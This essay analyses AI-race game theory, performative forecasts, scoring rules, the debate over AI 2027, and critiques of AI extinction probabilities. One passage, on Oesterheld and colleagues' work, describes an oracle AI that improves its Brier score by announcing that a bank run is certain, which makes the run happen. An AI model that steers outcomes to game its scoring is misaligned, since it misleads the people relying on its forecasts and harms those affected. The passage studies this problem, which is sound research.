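Models from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether warnings of catastrophe would slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to artificial general intelligence as a contest between two identical players. A catastrophe would hurt both equally whoever caused it, so its size does not affect when either player chooses to move. Similarly, in the dangerous version of the laboratories' race, if one laboratory is going to rush, the other gets −20 whatever it does, so the danger gives it no reason to hold back.

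But the danger does matter to a laboratory that expects its rival to be careful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper gives racing a safety level of 0.85, against 1 for a moratorium. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Suppose 0.85 is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the two countries are equally matched. If both pause, each expects 1 − 0.5*W*. A country certain to win a race would expect 0.85. Racing is therefore worse than a joint pause when *W* is below 0.3, even if it guarantees victory. A forecast that persuaded both countries that second place would be tolerable might do more to slow them than one that raised their estimate of the risk by a few points.

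*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. The laboratories were in this position when the chance of danger was 15%. Each state needs evidence that the other is keeping to the agreement, but inspections can expose military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race would be damaging enough for states to accept inspections that provide incomplete evidence or expose some secrets.

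Information about what rivals are doing can support restraint even when a forecast of how close they are to the prize undermines it. Suppose the laboratories play the "near" game repeatedly, and each will rush for good once it sees the other rush. A laboratory that rushes first gains 3 in each round until its rival responds, and loses 4 in every round after that. If the rival notices after one round, restraint is worthwhile when the chance of each further round is at least 43%. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the chance has to be at least 65%. A public forecast that the race is about to end also makes restraint harder, because it leaves less time for retaliation.

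*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a lag between what AI companies have built internally and what rivals can see, and a longer lag makes breaking an agreement more attractive. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each of two firms learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped. If each expects the other never to stop, both can end up racing forever. A dated forecast of transformative AI would do little to help these firms, which would gain more from a quick and reliable way to confirm that a rival had paused.

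Good news about safety can also speed up a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their effort to put into research. When safety work becomes 25% more effective, they raise that share from 50% to 61%. Across the range of improvements tested, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain, so better safety technology still reduces the risk overall. When safety work becomes 25% less effective, the laboratories raise the share to 95% and the risk reaches 89%. These results concern changes in the technology itself, but a forecast that changed laboratories' beliefs about it might affect their pace similarly.

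Forecasts of danger are also worth less to actors who can't slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the point of evaluating risk is to know when capabilities are about to exceed what developers can make safe, so that they can hold back in time. A race weakens their ability to hold back, which makes the evaluation much less valuable.

All these models assume that rivals calculate well and expect each other to do the same, but real rivals may not. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a race between companies that lasts nine rounds on average. A safe step advances a company by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5, but each unsafe step adds to the company's own risk of losing everything. People played in more varied ways than the language models, which tended towards extreme strategies. Some real laboratories might therefore stay careful after a forecast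 that should, in theory, make them all rush, and others might rush without such a forecast.

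## Published forecasts that change what they predict

In the laboratories' race, a public forecast changed how the rivals behaved but not whether the AI system was near. A real forecast might also change how soon the system arrives. Investors who read that transformative AI is close may fund faster development, and governments may restrict the companies building it. A forecast is *performative* if announcing it changes the probability of the event it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if the announcement makes it come true and self-defeating if the announcement makes it false.

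The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this problem ruled out accurate economic forecasting. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued in his 1928 thesis that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described. He liked to illustrate the difficulty with Sherlock Holmes, who flees London on the Dover train with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes can get off at Canterbury or stay on to Dover, and Moriarty wants to pick the same station. If a newspaper forecast that Holmes would go to Dover, Moriarty would go there, and Holmes, having read the same newspaper, would get off at Canterbury. If it forecast Canterbury, Holmes would stay on to Dover.

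Stating a probability helps only slightly. If the newspaper puts the chance that Holmes goes to Dover above 50%, Moriarty goes to Dover and Holmes doesn't. If it puts the chance below 50%, the reverse happens. At exactly 50%, neither man has a reason to prefer either station. Holmes might toss a coin, which would make the forecast accurate, but he has no particular reason to do that either.

### When an accurate public forecast exists

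In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, replied that an accurate public forecast is possible as long as people's reaction doesn't jump as the forecast varies. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short version of the proof. Let *R*(*q*) be the true probability of the event once a forecaster has announced *q*. The forecast is accurate if *R*(*q*) = *q*, and such a *q* is called a *fixed point*. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, *R*(0) is at least 0 and *R*(1) is at most 1. So as *q* rises from 0 to 1, *R*(*q*) starts at or above *q* and ends at or below it. If *R* has no jumps, the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

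Suppose a respected forecaster announces a probability *q* that some company will build a certain AI system by the end of 2031, and that investors' reaction makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.5*q*. If she announces 0.3, the true probability becomes 0.35, and if she announces 0.6, it becomes 0.5. The only accurate announcement is 0.4, the solution to *q* = 0.2 + 0.5*q*.

Suppose she forecasts a serious AI accident, and when she announces probability *q*, regulators' reaction makes the true probability 0.8 − 0.6*q*. The only accurate forecast is 0.5. If she announces 0.8, the probability falls to 0.32, and people may later call her an alarmist because she persuaded regulators to act. She would reduce the risk most by announcing that an accident was certain, which would lower the probability to 0.2. That forecast would be off by 0.8, and regulators who noticed would probably react less to her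 next one.

A forecaster who doesn't know the formula might find the accurate forecast by trial and error. If she starts at 0.8 in the accident example and each time announces the probability that her last forecast produced, her forecasts run 0.8, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, 0.54 and so on towards 0.5. This doesn't always work. If announcing *q* made the true probability 1 − *q*, she would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever and never reach 0.5, the accurate forecast.

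Companies that run predictive software face the same problem when they retrain a model on data that its earlier predictions affected. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of *performative prediction* in machine learning with a theorem about such retraining, explained by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. Retraining converges if people's reactions to the predictions are weak enough relative to the shape of the penalty for errors. For a single probability scored by squared error, it converges if any change in the forecast changes the true probability by at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of that amount.

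A video platform can account for how viewers react to its predictions by retraining its model thousands of times. Nobody can repeatedly announce an 0.8 probability of transformative AI and observe how often it arrives, so a forecaster of AI timelines has to estimate in advance how people will react to the forecast. This requires knowing about investors and regulators as well as AI.

### Reactions that jump

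The 1954 result fails if a small change in the forecast can make people's reaction jump. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some later writers thought smooth reactions so unrealistic that the result would rarely apply. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, an accurate public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

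The smoothness of the reaction probably depends on who is reacting. If thousands of investors each move their money at a different probability, the total changes gradually. A single government deciding whether to ban a type of AI training has only two options, so its reaction changes all at once.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true probability 0%, and any other forecast makes it 100%, so no published forecast can be accurate.

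Their solution is a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate probability for each response people might make. The forecaster would say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both claims are accurate whatever the policymakers do. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the announcement is linked to the outcome other than through the response in the condition, knowing only which things can affect which others isn't enough to guarantee that an accurate forecast exists. Their real-world example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts temperatures for several levels of pollution.

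The AI Futures Project's latest timelines are conditional too, since they assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government reads them and slows AI down, that won't prove them wrong. But the forecasts could still change the date by drawing more money and researchers into AI, and the condition doesn't rule that out.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can also become calibrated by randomising, however abruptly people react. In a series of outbreaks like the one above, she could toss a coin before each forecast to choose between announcing 50% and 51%. An outbreak would follow about half the time, so her forecasts, taken together as "roughly 50%", would be well calibrated. But there would be an outbreak every time she said 50% and never when she said 51%, so the forecasts would be useless to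 anyone who treated the two numbers as much the same. Perdomo concedes that such forecasts are often undesirable. The method also needs many rounds, which AI timelines don't offer.

### What a forecaster paid for accuracy would announce

Some events have more than one accurate forecast. Suppose AI companies are negotiating a safety agreement. If the public forecast of a deal is below 40%, the negotiators become discouraged and the true probability is 10%. If the forecast is 40% or more, they keep negotiating and the true probability is 70%. The forecaster can accurately announce either 10% or 70%.

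When a forecast matches the true probability *p*, its expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the lower announcement and 0.21 for the higher one. A forecaster paid for accuracy announces 0.1 to get the lower score, and the agreement probably fails. If the event were a disaster, the same incentive would lead her to the better outcome. The Brier score rewards her for making the event more predictable, regardless of whether the outcome is good.

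A forecaster can improve her score by understanding the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *learning*, or by changing the world to fit her forecast, which they call *steering*. In an extreme case, people might respond to a forecast in a way that makes any announced probability come true. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would then be equally accurate, but 50% would tell people very little about what will happen, while 0% or 100% would make the outcome certain.

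*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers "oracle" AIs, which might seem safe because they would only answer questions. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money according to the forecast, so 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so training an AI on that score would not favor the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank, over the 90% one.

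The AI would choose neither, because it would get its best score by exaggerating. Under the formula that Oesterheld and colleagues use for the readers' reaction, announcing that a run is certain makes one about 95% likely. The AI's expected Brier score would then be only 0.054, and the bank would almost certainly fail.

A forecaster may also gain by misreporting when there is only one accurate forecast. If she announces *q*, her expected Brier score is *R*(*q*)(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *R*(*q*))*q*². With the investors' reaction, *R*(*q*) = 0.2 + 0.5*q*, this simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1*q*. Lower scores are better, so her best announcement is 0, although she knows that the true probability would then be 0.2. Her expected score is 0.2 if she announces 0 and 0.24 if she announces the accurate forecast, 0.4.

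In the accident example, the accurate forecast of 0.5 gets the best score only by coincidence. If the reaction were 0.9 − 0.6*q*, the accurate forecast would be 0.5625 and the best-scoring one about 0.545. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations of 948 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.1.

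When an event has only two outcomes and the strength of the reaction is limited, a scoring rule can make the forecaster's best announcement as close to accurate as desired. But the stakes become absurd. The rule might pay millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near a half. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can do this. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan 2022) studies a model in which the user of the forecast can also audit the forecaster, and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

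It may be easier to use forecasters who can't influence the event. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if something happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show in a model that if each trader is small, the market's forecast is close to accurate. A small trader barely moves the price, so she has little to gain from trying to influence the event. A well-known forecaster whose announcements make headlines has more opportunity to influence it, even if she wants a reputation for being right rather than money.

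### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

Some experts care what people do with their forecasts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the forecast is 40% or more, and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%. Announcing 40% worsens his expected Brier score by only (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01, so he will exaggerate if the booking is worth more to him than that penalty.

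The mayor can make him honest by paying him the value of the lost booking whenever she uses the park, on top of a reward for accuracy. Boutilier shows that if she knows that value only roughly, she can still limit how much he exaggerates. This would be hard to apply to AI companies. A company may attract investors by predicting that powerful AI will arrive soon, or avoid regulation by predicting that it will arrive late. Outsiders don't know how much the company gains from either forecast, and probably couldn't afford to compensate it if they did.

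A good record of calibration doesn't rule out manipulation. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example in which rain follows a rainy day 80% of the time and a dry day 20% of the time. A forecaster who announces those figures passes a calibration test. So does one who mixes the two kinds of day into two groups and announces 60% for one group and 40% for the other, but a forecaster who announces 100% and 0% fails.

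An expert can exploit this. Suppose he advises the funder on many grants, each of which depends on a different AI milestone and has the same payoffs as her original choice between the quick and slow projects. In half of these cases the true probability of early arrival is 15%, and in the other half it is 45%. He wants her to choose the quick project, which she will do if he says 37.5% or more. (At exactly 37.5% she is indifferent, so assume that she goes along with him.)

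He announces 37.5% in every 45% case and in a third of the 15% cases. Three quarters of his 37.5% forecasts are therefore for 45% cases and one quarter are for 15% cases, which averages 37.5%, so he is perfectly calibrated. He gets his way two thirds of the time instead of half. Her average payoff is 7, the same as with no advice, compared with 7.6 if he were honest. She could catch him by comparing his forecasts with those of someone who separates the two kinds of case, but not by testing his calibration.

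Conditional forecasts bring a different problem, because people see only the result of the option they choose. Suppose a minister will adopt whichever of two AI safety plans has the better forecast, and will pay the forecaster according to how accurate he was about the plan she adopts. The true chances of success are 60% and 10%. If he reports both honestly, she adopts the better plan and his expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If he instead says the better plan has only a 5% chance, she adopts the worse one, his expected score improves to 0.09, and nobody finds out that he lied because the better plan is never tried.

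*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) explains the standard remedy, in which the decision-maker chooses at random and every option has some chance of being chosen. Forecasters who lie about any option then risk being found out. But few governments would choose at random whether to pause AI development, since the method requires the decision-maker to sometimes adopt a plan she expects to be worse. If she does so only rarely, the rewards have to vary enormously to keep forecasters honest.

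Wang and Pfeiffer propose asking forecasters to predict something that the decision doesn't affect. If the minister has her own independent evidence about a plan, she can ask the forecasters to predict what it shows and score them on that before she decides. This works only if the evidence is a good guide to whether the plan will succeed.

### Copying other people's timelines

People often form their AI timelines partly by copying others, and for their own plans this is usually sensible. Suppose ten forecasters make independent estimates of when an AI milestone will arrive, each with an average squared error of 1. If one of them adopts the average of all ten estimates, her average squared error falls to 0.1.

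Publishing forecasts can make their average less accurate. Suppose ten forecasters speak in turn, and each announces the average of her own estimate and the estimates of everyone before her. A reader who thinks the announcements are independent will average them, not realising that the first person's estimate has influenced all ten. His average squared error is 0.17, compared with 0.1 if each forecaster had published only her own estimate. The announcements will also tend to be closer together than independent estimates, so he is likely to be more confident in a less accurate forecast. He would do better to use only the last announcement, but to know that, he would need to know how the forecasters had arrived at their numbers.

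The damage can be greater if people announce only a verdict. Suppose each forecaster has private evidence that is right two thirds of the time, and they take turns saying "early" or "late". If the first two say "early", the third should too, even if her own evidence suggests "late", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the group learns nothing more in this *deference cascade*. If forecasters follow their own evidence when the total is evenly balanced, the group eventually settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however many people join. A majority vote among 101 independent forecasters would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

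This gives forecasters a reason to publish an independent view, preferably as a number. If a forecaster moves from 80% to 70%, readers can tell that she has contrary evidence, which they would miss if she had written "early" both times. She doesn't have to act on her independent view. She could say, "My own reading of the evidence gives 50%, but I plan on 35% because people I respect think it's less likely." Some AI forecasters already report something closer to their own view for this reason. They can't completely separate their own views from other forecasters' views, because much of what they know comes from talking to each other.

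### The reception of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025, caused an argument about forecasts that change what they predict. It tells a detailed story of AI's development with two endings, one in which AI kills everyone and another in which people slow down and survive. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that it was a forecast, not a recommendation, and that they hoped it wouldn't come true. They wanted to show where AI was heading by default.

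The title of *AI 2027* misled some readers about the authors' timelines. They set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group started writing. By the time they published it, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. A story can reasonably be set in a different year from its authors' medians, but few readers will check a footnote to learn that the dates differ.

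Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, wrote soon afterwards that trying to predict AI accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She expanded on this in a podcast interview, Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. In her view, the authors' credentials and smooth narrative made the scenario look inevitable, while their hope that it wouldn't happen was buried in a footnote. She wanted them to identify the main causes of AI progress and what readers could do to change its direction. A friend of hers who worked in AI safety had found the scenario depressing and discouraging.

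The two endings weaken the charge of inevitability, because they present the result as something people could still affect. Huang replied that the choice between them comes down to a close vote in a small committee. A reader outside that committee learns little about what she could do.

She also worried that forecasts can create what they predict. Her example was venture capital, where excitement about a product attracts the money that makes it win. Her interviewer compared this to the early Cold War. If people start by assuming that a rival country wants to escalate, they treat whatever it does as confirmation, and their response causes the escalation they feared. On this view, a vivid story about a race between the United States and China could encourage both to race.

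Kokotajlo replied to Huang online. By her account, he said the authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. They planned to publish policy recommendations later, because these would make more sense once people understood the default path. He also thought a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence. Huang found this reasonable, but thought he underrated his own influence and could have waited to publish the scenario and recommendations together.

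They partly disagree about how strongly *R* responds to *q*. If readers hardly react, the forecast can do little harm, but also little good as a warning. Kokotajlo's position makes most sense if different audiences react differently. AI companies already had their own reasons to expect rapid progress and to compete, so they may have learned little from the scenario, whereas many voters and politicians had not thought about rapid progress. A forecast that mainly reached them might slow AI down. Nobody has measured either group's reaction, so neither the critics nor the defenders can show whether the scenario encouraged racing.

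Conditional forecasts could have answered much of Huang's criticism, for instance by giving one probability of disaster if companies continued as they were and another if governments required specific safety tests. Reboot's interviewer made a similar point about climate scientists, who often combine their predictions with the actions the science supports. Conditional forecasts would have made a duller story, and perhaps fewer people would have read it.

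### Influence and the 2026 calls to slow down

Showing that people read a forecast is easier than showing that it changed what they did. US vice-president JD Vance has reportedly read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that it changed any government policy. Huang's account of her discouraged friend is better evidence of an effect, though only on one person's mood. More convincing evidence would be a record of a decision, such as board minutes showing that directors postponed a product after reading a forecast, or a company's plans from before and after the forecast appeared.

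Without such records, the order of events is not enough to show that a forecast influenced someone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, one of several appeals that year to control the speed of AI development. It came 17 months after *AI 2027*, but he had been publicly predicting very powerful AI within a few years since at least January 2025, before the scenario came out. He also runs a company that builds such systems and can see their progress, so he could have reached the same view if nobody had written *AI 2027*. Even when an appeal cites a forecast, the author may have already made up his mind and cited it to persuade others.

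Appeals of this kind are performative. People who say that AI is coming too fast and ask everyone to slow down hope to make their own prediction false. They may also have a stake in the response, since a leading company could benefit if its rivals slowed down more than it did. If transformative AI then arrives late, the date alone won't show whether the warning was wrong or whether it worked. Amodei and others could make their claims easier to check by publishing two forecasts, one assuming that companies carry on as before and one assuming that they slow down.

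## What tournaments and experiments show about forecast quality

The funder could work out that one adviser was worth hiring and another was not because she knew that the first was right 80% of the time and the second only 55%. Nobody can give her such figures for real forecasts about AI, so she has to infer them from forecasters' past accuracy. For the most alarming forecasts, there may be no relevant record.

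### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because forecasters cannot justify such estimates to a sceptic.

A forecaster might count similar cases from the past, as car insurers do. This works only if the past cases, known as the *reference class*, are enough like the new one. Even in politics the choice is debatable. Tetlock's example is Greece leaving the euro, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. People have compared extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, with the industrial revolution and with accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from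 any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

She might instead calculate the risk from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, although nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe. They extrapolate from the frequency of thousands of smaller impacts, and use nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when AI will match human abilities by assuming that it needs as much computation as a brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

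That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. A good record on other subjects gives little reason to trust it, because skill may not carry over. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, few people would start preparing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, especially if the limits burden some people more than others, as a ban on companies openly releasing AI models would. A probability that nobody can explain is not a reason those companies have to accept. The argument applies even if the forecasts are accurate, so better track records alone would not fully answer it.

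Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. They think forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, can be useful because forecasters can build a track record on them. But the milestones need careful definitions. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance in exams on mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think reveals little about whether AI can replace workers.

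The funder's decision is outside their main target because she is spending her own money and forecasting when AI will reach some level of capability.

### The 2022 tournament

The estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor examine most closely come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were *superforecasters*, people with records of unusually accurate forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. Forecasts about events as far off as 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the forecasters, so for distant events the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts.

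These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures may not match what the two groups think now.

Months of debate changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that there was little evidence to change anyone's mind, and that the forecasts mostly reflect the beliefs participants started with. They also worry that in future rounds, the best way to predict other people's forecasts may be to copy the published medians, which would bring the estimates closer together without anyone having learned anything.

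On 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. This result does not support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust the superforecasters if readers must choose one group. They based that advice on earlier research in which trained forecasters did better than subject experts. The later result removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, but it doesn't show that 3% is better, since accuracy on events over three years may reveal little about accuracy on an unprecedented event over eighty years.

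An eightfold disagreement matters for some decisions and not others. If a safety measure is worth taking whenever the chance of extinction is above 0.1%, it is justified under both medians. If the threshold is 1%, it is justified under the experts' median but not the superforecasters'. Precautions with small downsides can therefore be justified across a wide range of estimates, while a ban on some kinds of AI development may not be.

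### Could a track record reveal the error?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that both medians are far too high, because people who think AI will be powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They argue that nobody could detect such an exaggeration from the forecasters' records.

The calculation uses the *logarithmic score*, in which a forecaster's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Her penalty is 0.01 if she gave it 99%, 4.6 if she gave it 1%, and infinite if she gave it zero.

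Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor say each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first forecaster had a 95% chance of getting the better score, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

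The steps for the logarithmic score are as follows:

1. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the total.
2. Averaged over all events, the cautious forecaster's penalty is higher by about *ε*²/4, where *ε* is the lowest probability she will state. With *ε* = 0.01, the difference is 0.000025.
3. Luck has a far larger effect. The penalty for a single forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5, even for the perfect forecaster.
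4. After *N* forecasts each, the difference between their average penalties has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/*N*). For the perfect forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected difference of 0.000025 must be 1.645 times that standard deviation, which requires *N* to be about 2 billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor worked only with powers of *ε* and ignored constants such as the 4 in step 2, so their figure of a hundred million is too low for the case they describe. That would strengthen their argument, but they also assumed that the two forecasters predict different events. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions, so the two forecasters would get identical scores on 99% of the events, and most of the luck would cancel out.

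| | Forecasts needed on different events | Forecasts needed on the same events |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | About 2 billion | Roughly 100,000 |
| Brier score | About 2 trillion | Roughly 100,000 |

No tournament has 100,000 questions. Even if one did, the comparison would depend on about 1,000 events with a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those would happen.

An organiser could test forecasters on rare events with fewer questions, something like 1,000, by asking only about rare events. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if her forecasts were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

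So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call systematic overestimates of rare events "simply empirically undetectable". The difficulty is finding 300 events similar enough to extinction from AI that a forecaster's mistakes about them would cast doubt on her forecast of extinction. This is the reference class problem again, and the enormous numbers add little to it.

They are right that the error would matter if it existed. Suppose the probability that AI will kill 8 billion people is one in a million, so the expected number of deaths is 8,000. If a forecaster states the probability as 1%, the expected number becomes 80 million, 10,000 times as many. A policy that removed the risk but did as much harm as a million deaths would seem well worth adopting at 1% and would be a terrible mistake at one in a million. Yet the exaggeration worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.0001,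 because the score doesn't depend on what people do with a forecast. An underestimate of the same size would be just as dangerous and nearly as hard to detect until the disaster happened.

This kind of mistake matters less to the funder. Her break-even probability is 0.375, so she picks the slow project whether the chance of early AI is 1% or one in a million. Errors in probabilities near zero matter mainly when the possible loss is enormous compared with the cost of preventing it.

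Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that the logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range, because the penalty for a very low forecast can be severe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the lower figure. This is also the probability she should use to calculate expected harm, so it isn't an exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that the score rewards the average, and suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by their true belief, but the median would be the wrong figure for a decision based on expected value.

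### Replies from people who forecast

Defenders of forecasting reply that many important events lack a clear reference class. Nobody has good data on how often a conventional war between modern powers turns nuclear, but governments still have to judge whether a particular step would make that more likely. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the view that every event is unique in some respect, depending on how one defines the reference class.

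Defenders of numerical forecasts can also point to cases in which numbers helped. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, news outlets published articles confidently saying that an invasion was unlikely. But this is one case, and defenders could have chosen it because it turned out well. Russia had also invaded Ukrainian territory in 2014, so forecasters had more to go on than they have for extinction from AI.

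Numbers can be useful even when nobody can check them against the outcome, because they expose contradictions. Suppose an official puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. He also puts the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down a national power grid at 1%, and says such an attack would raise his extinction estimate to one in a thousand. His current estimate should then be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure he gave. If he had called the extinction risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely but worrying", nobody would have noticed the contradiction.

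The blogger Scott Alexander defended probabilities for unrepeatable events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared. He makes the familiar point that words such as "unlikely" are too vague to plan with. He also argues that giving a number doesn't imply expertise. A person can reasonably give heads a 50% chance both for a fair coin and for one she suspects is biased, if she doesn't know which way. The 50% doesn't show how much evidence she has, but people can ask her.

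Alexander's main evidence is the success of teams such as Samotsvety, whose members win forecasting competitions. If Samotsvety gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader who relies on that and similar figures will do better over time than one who makes up her own. He concludes that it makes sense to call 17% the chance of impeachment, even though nobody can rerun the presidency.

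This answers people who think such probabilities are meaningless, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold that view. They cite Alexander's essay and largely agree with it. They object that forecasts of extinction are unreliable, and Samotsvety's record on impeachments and elections can't show whether they are right.

Alexander's coin example also leaves out how much new evidence could change an estimate, which a planner needs to know. She would learn nothing new from past tosses of a coin she knows is fair, but ten tosses of the suspect coin might change her estimate a lot, so it is worth paying to see them. Alexander is right that a single number can't convey this difference and doesn't have to, because a forecaster can separately state how far her estimate might move after another month of research.

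He is less convincing when he says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% chance. If the same person divided the future into extinction, a lesser catastrophe and no catastrophe, the same reasoning would give extinction one third. The same problem arose with doubling times and doublings per year. More practically, he points out that nobody is in that position, because people know that most technologies have not destroyed the world and can start their estimates from that fact.

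Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Taken strictly, this advice rules out any policy whose benefits would not outweigh its drawbacks at zero risk. Whatever the evidence showed, a government that followed it would reject the same policies as one that was certain AI posed no danger. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. They could defend their advice with their argument about legitimacy, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. But that is a principle about how governments should treat citizens, and people who think the danger is serious may reasonably weigh it against the duty to protect them.

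A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that even an accurate estimate can mislead, because it may already assume that people will respond to the risk. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth and expected governments to deflect it, they would give a low probability of extinction, but governments would still need to act. Scientists avoid this confusion with asteroids by stating the risk if nobody responds. AI forecasters can rarely do the same, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway, so it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. The conditional forecasts discussed earlier would help if each one named a specific policy.

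### Does a precise number carry information?

Lowenthal objected that numbers make an analyst's judgment look more precise than it is. Friedman and colleagues tested this with forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a series of tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015. One question, for example, was whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. If the numbers were falsely precise, rounding them should not have made the forecasts less accurate, and might even have improved them by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

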